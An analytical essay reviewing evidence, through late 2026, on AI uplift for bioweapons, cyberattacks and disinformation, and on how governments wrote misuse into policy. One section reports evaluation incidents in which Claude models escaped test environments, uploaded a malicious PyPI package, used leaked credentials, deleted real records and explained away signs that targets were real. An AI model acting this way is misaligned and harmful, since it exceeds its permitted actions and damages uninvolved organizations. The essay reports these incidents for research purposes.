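Apart from the main result, the models seem to have helped a little. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models did it about six days sooner. That group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a reduction in success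 and no effect, but not an increase as large as Zhang and colleagues had found. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Because so few participants succeeded, the main comparison was weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. The study is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is too weak to show that the models made no difference.

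### Why the computer and the laboratory disagree

| Study | Participants | Models | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three in the main comparison | Two from summer 2023 | Attack plan | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9 |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written answers | Accuracy higher by 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10 |
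| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Several from 2025 | Biology problems on a computer | About 17% correct against 5% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 beginners | o1 | Three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Several from mid-2025 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% completed all three |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies measured different things. But the third and last rows differ too much to ignore, particularly as the two studies used many of the same models.

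One reason is that a model can answer an exam question by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than beginners who were using them, so a participant could do well by copying. Copying isn't enough in laboratory work with living cells, where the person has to understand the advice, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in these tests, using the right technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask. In their trial, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without grew more convinced that they were missing out.

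A model can also help modestly at every stage of laboratory work without producing a visible benefit at the end, because a project succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose that a project has three stages and that a beginner has a 40% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If a model raises each chance to 45%, the total rises only to about 9%. In a group of 76 people, that means about seven finishers instead of five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

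Until recently, most people blamed the remaining gap on tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of Hong's trial, complicates that explanation. Rodriguez works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that also contributed to Zhang's study, and the reanalysis was a joint project with RAND. It uses the trial's conversations and notebooks to examine the DNA task, which begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a step that requires no manual skill.

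In the original analysis, 56 participants with models had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues count just 29 people who used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, which raises the success rate from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice on a problem they should have been good at. Better models can fix that, though not poor manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. The 41% may be too optimistic for beginners in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

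Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. Somebody can learn to handle basic equipment in days or weeks, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has written about takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. Hong's trial gives them some support, because more than half of the participants without a model learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. The internet was enough for many people, which leaves less for a model to add.

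### What developers decided about their own models

AI companies had to decide how to release each new model before these arguments were settled. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so partly because beginners in the company's own trials had done notably better with the model at planning how to acquire a bioweapon. gentic.news, an AI news site, points out that Anthropic was still uncertain whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to beginners.

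Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

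Anthropic had by then updated its definition of the higher threshold, a revision listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Judgments from before and after the change may therefore not be comparable. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

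These decisions are weaker evidence than a published trial. A company may treat a model as dangerous only because it can't prove the model is safe, and outsiders can't check most of the tests. But the decisions were costly, so they are less likely to have been only for show. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations that want Mythos for biomedical research have to apply for it.

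The warnings have also moved from beginners towards people with training. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote markedly better plans for a catastrophic scenario with a model than without one, although none was fully workable. In September 2026, the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. Because biology is dual-use, research that could support a weapon doesn't prove that anyone wanted one. But when Walsh wrote in March 2024, nobody had reported any case of biological misuse involving AI.

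The published laboratory trials tested only beginners, who were held back by a lack of practical skills. Trained biologists already have those skills and can recognize bad advice. There are far fewer of them, but each may gain more from a model.

### How good was the 2023 forecast?

In his 2023 testimony for Anthropic, Amodei forecast only a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years, so no single outcome can prove him wrong. The absence of an attack would not count against the forecast either, because companies added safeguards. A fairer test is whether models without safeguards could do what he described by July 2026.

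Models could largely supply the knowledge that a person can look up, reason about or write down. Within two years, a model outperformed specialists at troubleshooting in their own fields, and beginners using models outperformed experts on several written tests. The forecast's straight-line reasoning was crude, but it predicted progress on this kind of knowledge well, and better than a skeptic extrapolating from the RAND study would have.

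The laboratory evidence is less favorable to the forecast. Hong's trial was under way on the second anniversary of the testimony, and even with the filters switched off, models still gave beginners wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to use. The forecast that models would supply "all the missing pieces" had therefore not come true at two years. The best evidence at three years is Anthropic's judgment, from June 2026, that Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold. If that is correct, the forecast came roughly true just before its deadline, at least for known weapons. But Anthropic both made the forecast and decided whether its model had met it, and "meaningfully help" is a lower bar than supplying everything missing.

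Hong and colleagues' trial can't settle the matter because its models are now more than a year old. Repeating it with 2026 models and some participants with laboratory experience would be a much better test. Rodriguez and colleagues think such a study could find greater uplift because the mistakes they traced in the old conversations no longer occur.

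## How strong was the case on cyberattacks and disinformation?

In 2023 researchers had only modest evidence that chatbots helped hackers, and more evidence that chatbots could write good propaganda. The warnings about hacking have nevertheless held up better. By 2026, spies and criminals were using AI agents to carry out large parts of real break-ins. AI models had also become better than champion debaters at changing people's minds in conversation, but there is little evidence that they are this persuasive outside experiments.

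People often confuse capability, observed use and measured harm. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Observed use means that someone has caught a criminal or propagandist using a model. Measured harm is the damage that would not have happened without AI, and it is by far the hardest to establish. For example, if a fraudster is caught using a chatbot to write an email he could have written himself, that counts as observed use but not as measured harm.

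### Early malware and GPT-4

Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes what a security company's analysts found on underground hacking forums in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. One user had posted a simple program that copied a victim's documents and sent them to a server. Another shared an encryption tool, which he called the first script he had ever written. With some repairs, it could have become ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Someone else had produced code that looked up cryptocurrency prices, a small part of an online black market. Most of the fraud schemes forum users discussed in early 2023 involved selling AI-generated pictures.

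The analysts called the tools "pretty basic", reported no victims, and thought it too early to tell whether criminals would take to ChatGPT. They concluded that many of the criminals using it could not program, but their examples were mixed. The person who made the encryption tool had little technical skill, while the person who made the document-stealing tool plainly had some and was teaching others. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, discussed the same findings in Schneier on Security's *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023). He thought the code "isn't that good", but that it gave less skilled hackers new abilities and would improve.

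In March the European Union's police agency, Europol, warned that chatbots could worsen disinformation, fraud and cybercrime, according to Silicon Republic's *Europol warns ChatGPT in the wrong hands can worsen crime* (2023). The warning came from workshops in which experts tried ChatGPT on potentially criminal tasks, as eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* explains. Such workshops can show what a chatbot will do when asked, but not how often criminals ask or whether the answers help them.

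The most careful and most reassuring assessment of the time was in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, for which outside security experts compared the model with tools that hackers already had. GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in a program if the code was short enough to process at once, but it was poor at writing exploits, the code that uses a weakness to break in. It did not improve on existing tools for scouting a target or moving through a network, and it was worse than them at finding new weaknesses. Given background on a company, it could draft realistic phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, but it struggled to gather that background itself. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was not vastly better at hacking than earlier models, though it might make some steps of an attack cheaper.

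Anyone who warned of serious AI cyberattacks in 2023 was therefore extrapolating, as the writers on biology were, but with better reason. In the laboratory trials, beginners got stuck on living cells and unfamiliar equipment, whereas a hacker needs only a computer. A faulty program also fails quickly and visibly, so an attacker can send the error message back to the model and try again. And criminals were known to be interested, since many already made a living from hacking. The main reason for doubt was that defenders might gain more than attackers from the same models, as Anderljung and colleagues had conceded.

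### AI in real break-ins

In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The company suspected that a state-sponsored group was behind it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's investigators found that every class of attacker they examined had since adopted the same method. In most of the operations, AI agents scouted the target, broke in and copied the data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

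One operation was Russian espionage. Anthropic's findings match public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The operators targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Their agents also monitored whether security products had started to detect their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing a new detection rule, which forced the attackers to spend time on new tools, but attackers lose much less time when agents rewrite the malware for them.

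Anthropic also found criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. The same person gathered login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Some of them ran their AI on a key stolen from a victim for roughly three weeks. Those attacks would at first have seemed to the AI company to come from a legitimate customer.

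These cases establish that hackers have used AI and that their victims suffered real losses. It is less clear how much of the loss AI caused. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Russian intelligence had been breaking into Western governments for years before AI chatbots became available. Anthropic's investigators describe "uplift" in the speed, scale and depth of attacks, but they had no comparison group of similar hackers without AI. Their most convincing evidence is the speed, because a few people could hardly have worked through that many companies by hand in a day and a half.

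We also can't tell from these cases how common AI-assisted hacking is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable rather than typical, which would tend to make AI look more important than it usually is. But it sees only the attackers it catches using its own models, so the cases leave out those who use other companies' models or run open ones themselves.

The hackers used Anthropic's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable ones, whose safeguards sharply limit help with hacking. Even the ordinary models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the 2023 proposals that exempted GPT-4 and called for rules on its successors targeted roughly the right models.

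### Models that left their test environment

The clearest sign of how far AI models' hacking ability has come emerged by accident. Developers often test this ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organizations during such exercises. Anthropic added a fourth incident and a longer analysis in September. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

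The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for money to pay for one and tried credentials for online payment services. When that failed, it found a free email provider, opened an account on PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

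In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into several unrelated accounts, then stopped after writing in its reasoning that the accounts were real. It probably stopped by luck, because it continued in most reruns from the same point.

This is much stronger evidence of capability than anything from 2023. GPT-4 had been poor at exploiting a weakness that someone had already pointed out. These models, running without their usual safeguards, worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours and got into systems that nobody had prepared for them. OpenAI also disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute,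 a government body that tests models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

None of this was misuse. The testers told the models to attack an invented target on a practice machine to find out how dangerous the models were, and nobody involved wanted to steal from a security company.

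Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. It revised this view after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5's behavior barely changed when the evidence that its surroundings were real was made clearer, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to misalignment. The models explained away signs that the targets were real and kept pursuing the exercise even where this could do harm. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

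The incidents don't amount to a full loss of control either. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt by them to hide their actions or evade oversight. The incidents were closest to the accidents that Ho and colleagues covered after discussing misuse. Counting them as misuse would wrongly treat them as support for the 2023 warnings about criminals, when they support the warnings about unreliable systems.

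The incidents do bear on loss of control, though. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested for OpenAI whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. Mythos 5 tried to gather resources on a small scale when it looked for money, a phone number and an email account, although it did this to complete an exercise that people had set. The same abilities would help a criminal, so evidence about either loss of control or misuse is often evidence about both. METR is investigating the incidents independently.

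### What people feared from automated propaganda

In a January 2023 study that Ho and colleagues cited, Josh Goldstein and colleagues described how propagandists might use language models. They expected influence operations to become cheaper, which would bring in new groups and let existing ones produce far more. A model could write fluently in a language the propagandists spoke badly. It could also word every message differently, making fake accounts harder to find, since investigators often look for repeated text. They based this forecast on what the models could do, and acknowledged how much depended on who chose to use them.

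The evidence on capability was better for disinformation than for hacking. Earlier studies had found that political appeals written by GPT-3 were nearly as effective as those written by people. OpenAI's testers thought GPT-4 "can rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. It could also plan a campaign to divide a group and tailor messages to a particular person, though its factual errors made it less useful where reliability mattered. In October 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence (reproduced in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

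The same month, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that such fears were overblown. They did not dispute that models could write misinformation, but they thought there was already more of it online than people wanted to read, and that the people who read much of it were mostly a small group who went looking for it. They argued that better-quality misinformation would not help propagandists much, since crude fakes and real pictures with false captions already worked well enough. They also doubted that personalized messages were especially persuasive, and pointed out that propagandists would still have to get them in front of the right people.

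The two sides agreed about what AI could do but disagreed about what limited the harm from disinformation. AI would remove the limit if it was the cost of writing, but would make little difference if it was the public's attention. Testing GPT-4 could not have settled this, because the answer depended on how audiences behave.

### Better than debaters

Experiments since then have confirmed that AI can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points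 further on a 100-point scale. It also beat professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Unrestricted, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were very bad at telling which persuaders were making things up. This helps anyone who wants to deceive people, provided that those people will read long replies.

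The effects also faded. Among people the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, the charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI disinformation can persuade people. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially increase belief as well as reduce it. But a correction afterwards reversed the increase, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused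 to try. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy were hardly any more likely to promote it in mock social media posts, so the false beliefs may not have spread far.

The fear of disinformation tailored to individuals, which Anderljung and colleagues raised in 2023, now looks mistaken. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports a study of more than 42,000 people and 19 models in which packing in facts made the models more persuasive, while personalizing the message did little. Simon had called disinformation fears overblown in 2023, and the study supports him on personalization.

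### Looking for the effects

Several experiments concerned real elections or campaign methods. In one, a six-minute conversation with a chatbot moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100, more than campaign advertisements usually manage, according to PsyPost. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 people. Again, these results show what models can do when researchers recruit participants and give them a chatbot to talk to.

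A campaign has to find its own audience, and that takes up most of the money. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving of a quarter to a half is substantial, but it is far from the nearly free mass persuasion that people feared.

After the 2024 elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political uses of AI that *Wired* magazine had collected from around the world. About half were not meant to deceive. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the people behind the deceptive ones could have made similar content cheaply without AI. The collection would miss any campaign that nobody noticed, but it does not support the prediction that AI fakes would overrun the election year.

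Propagandists do use AI. Influence operations are one of the seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's September report, and state propaganda institutions are among the users the company caught. Political campaigns have also started using AI, though for open campaigning rather than disinformation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how some tried AI text messages in the 2026 US midterms, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

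Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working, and that we can't. This is a fair challenge, but a successful covert campaign would be hard to see, and advertisers and political parties would be slow to adopt a method that needs a long conversation with each person.

The best evidence on the gap between experiments and ordinary life is a field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). It had 3,160 participants in three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion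 moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Those figures slightly exaggerate the contrast. Measured in standard deviations, which compare a shift with the normal spread of opinion, the larger effect was about eleven times the smaller (0.36 against 0.034). Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that much of the larger effect would also fade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

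A one-point shift could still decide a close referendum, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. But only someone who controls a popular chatbot could run such a campaign, which means its developer or a government with power over the developer. The foreign propagandists described in the 2023 proposals lack that control and have to reach people from outside.

OpenAI also worried in 2023 that people may stop believing true reports if they know that anyone can fake anything. A politician caught on video can then claim that the video is fake. None of these experiments measured this damage, which would build up over years and be very hard to blame on any one model.

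### Comparing biology, hacking and disinformation

| | Worst plausible harm | How visible the harm is | Evidence in 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A pandemic that kills millions | Obvious after an attack, but attacks are very rare | Chatbots gave useful information, with no measured uplift | Large uplift on written tasks, little or none in the laboratory with mid-2025 models |
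| Cyberattacks | Long failures of hospitals, power or other vital systems | Victims often notice thefts and failures, but may not know whether AI helped | Simple malware, and a GPT-4 that was poor at exploits | Spies and criminals use AI agents throughout their attacks |
| Disinformation | A stolen election or a lasting loss of public trust | People can see the messages, but not their effect on opinion | Propaganda about as good as a person's | Persuasion beyond expert level in experiments, with little sign of it elsewhere |

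The warnings about cyberattacks have held up best, but only in their milder form. In 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues forecast that attacks would become cheaper and that more people would carry them out, and Anthropic's cases closely fit that forecast. Anderljung and colleagues had warned of cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm. The thefts of 2026 were serious for the people and companies involved, and perhaps for Ukraine's defense, but not catastrophes on the scale of a pandemic.

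The 2023 writers correctly predicted that models would be able to produce disinformation, but so far little evidence supports their predictions about its effects. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument was about audiences, so it did not underestimate anything important about the technology, and the field experiment supports it.

Of the three risks, biological attacks could do the most harm, but they are also the hardest to learn about from experience. Companies can count computer break-ins, and researchers can survey voters before and after a conversation with an AI model. Nobody can wait for a few biological attacks to find out whether models make them more likely, so decisions about that risk have to depend on laboratory trials and on developers' judgments of their own models.

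## How did governments write misuse into policy?

Between July and November 2023, five prominent official texts on AI mentioned misuse, along with loss of control or something close to it. Most contained only statements or promises. The exception was a US executive order, which required developers to report on their most powerful models and lasted less than fifteen months. Britain and the United States also set up testing bodies, which survived under new names. By June 2026, US policy on early access to new models addressed only hacking.

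### The Security Council's first debate on AI

In July 2023, the United Kingdom used its presidency of the UN Security Council to convene the council's first formal meeting on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) put malicious use first among the dangers to peace, warning that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a huge scale. He then turned to disinformation, accidents, malfunctioning systems, and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons or biotechnology. He briefly mentioned existential risk as something the technology's own creators had warned about.

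Guterres also told the council that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping operations, "causing great human suffering". He gave no examples, and his claim went well beyond the public evidence. Six months earlier, Check Point's analysts had found only basic tools on hacking forums and had reported no victims. The UN may have known of undisclosed attacks on its own networks.

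The council heard about both kinds of risk. According to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke about misuse and unpredictability, and pointed out that a system that improves understanding of biology could also help someone build a biological weapon. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told members that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction.

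Governments meant different things by misuse. Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023) reports that the US representative was concerned about censorship and repression, which are misuse by governments. Many Security Council members talked about autonomous weapons, and Russia's ambassador doubted that the council should be discussing AI. The risk that a non-expert would use a chatbot to make a pathogen, which was so important to Anderljung and colleagues, was only one of many concerns.

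Guterres came closest to the 2023 proposals. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the IPCC. But he also named obstacles, since powerful models were already available to the public and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross borders almost without trace. Both are good reasons to doubt that inspectors could do much about the misuse of models already in circulation. None of the other official texts of 2023 created such a body.

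### From company promises to the G7

The same month, seven leading AI companies agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more joined in September, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to red-team new models internally and externally, share information about dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and develop ways of marking AI-generated images and audio.

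The red-teamers were to give "significant attention" to five subjects. The first two were forms of misuse, the use of a system to help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons and to help find and exploit software weaknesses. The next two were what a system might do when connected to tools or physical equipment, and whether it could copy itself. The last was societal harm such as discrimination. Self-replication is one of the standard worries about loss of control and has little to do with misuse, so the companies had agreed to test for both dangers.

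The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then released. OpenAI's leaders had exempted existing systems in much the same way, as had Anderljung and colleagues. The Biden administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect.

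In October the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which is available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The code is plainly based on the White House list. In both, developers are asked to study how systems could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development, and identical wording adds that hacking abilities might have useful defensive applications.

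The G7 governments added nuclear weapons to the White House's list for red-teamers and specified that the people seeking weapons might be "non-state actors". They expanded the item on self-replication to include the possibility that a model would train other models. They also added disinformation and events that might set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city.

Each text reused wording from the one before it, so two official documents that name biological weapons do not amount to two separate findings that the danger was real. The G7 governments may have examined the evidence privately, but their code cites none.

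The G7's code lists eleven voluntary actions and left each government free to take its own approach. The G7 promised to develop ways to monitor whether companies followed the code. This arrangement was much weaker than the certification scheme Trager and colleagues proposed, which would have relied on trade bans for enforcement.

### The American definition of a dangerous model

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order was very broad, and misuse dominated only the part on safety and security. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, job losses and weaker competition before national security, and whole sections are about matters such as immigration and competition.

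That part depended on a new legal term, the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data instead of from labels written by people. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts.

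The model also had to perform very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gives three examples:

- **Weapons:** the model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** it enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets.
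- **Evasion of human control:** it permits people's control or oversight to be evaded "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Anderljung and colleagues had published almost the same examples in July, along with a fourth, personalized disinformation. The drafters had probably read their paper or talked to the same experts. They dealt with disinformation elsewhere in the order, mostly by asking for standards on labeling and detecting AI-generated content.

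A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible, given how cheaply Llama 2's safeguards had been removed.

### Reporting before anyone had shown a danger

The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on such models under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process and the model's weights from theft, and what their red-teamers had found. Until official guidance on testing was ready, they had to include any results on biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

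Officials could not wait for proof that a model was dangerous, so they judged risk by the computing power used to train it. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower.

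Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, in a single data center with fast connections between its machines. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in less than 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because chips don't sustain their theoretical maximum speed.

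The rules in the 2023 proposals would have missed most of the biological design tools that worried Sandbrink. The order's lower threshold addressed this gap and could cover some of them. It went further than the order's own definition, because developers would have had to report even a model that handles only proteins, which is hardly "applicable across a wide range of contexts".

Biden's order put biological weapons into a legal definition before his officials had established how much AI could help people make or use them. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate this, and required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Acting before having that evidence is defensible for a reporting duty, which costs companies fairly little and gives the government information it would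 otherwise lack, but it would have been harder to defend for a ban.

Biden's order did not give anyone the power to block a model's release. For models with published weights, a major concern for Gopal et al. and Seger et al., it required only a public consultation and a report.

The October 2023 US executive order was firmer about synthetic DNA. It told officials to write a framework for screening orders, and agencies that funded life-science research were to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. This partly adopted the proposal by Soice and colleagues to screen all synthetic DNA.

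### What British officials thought the evidence showed

The British government published three papers on risk before its summit at Bletchley Park. They were more careful about evidence than the texts governments negotiated, and they show that officials knew how little anyone had measured the risks.

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control under separate headings. Officials wrote that models could give tailored biological knowledge and laboratory instructions, but that it was unclear whether this added anything to a web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". They judged the effect of existing systems on biological and chemical risks "still limited". They also thought current models gave hackers limited help, but expected that help to grow. They saw already some evidence that AI-generated content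 was helping disinformation campaigns.

British officials gave loss of control nearly as much attention as misuse. They considered both people depending too heavily on AI systems and systems seeking influence for themselves. They noted that models showed early signs of relevant abilities, such as keeping up a lie in a simple game, but called a catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". They acknowledged that the evidence for misuse was weak and that the case for loss of control was mostly theoretical.

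The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew on intelligence assessments and ranked the dangers by likelihood. Officials considered digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images the most likely, and expected them to do the most harm up to 2025. They thought political manipulation might become as serious in that period. They also listed help with weapons among the significant risks, but thought an attacker would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge. These barriers had been falling, and AI might make them fall faster.

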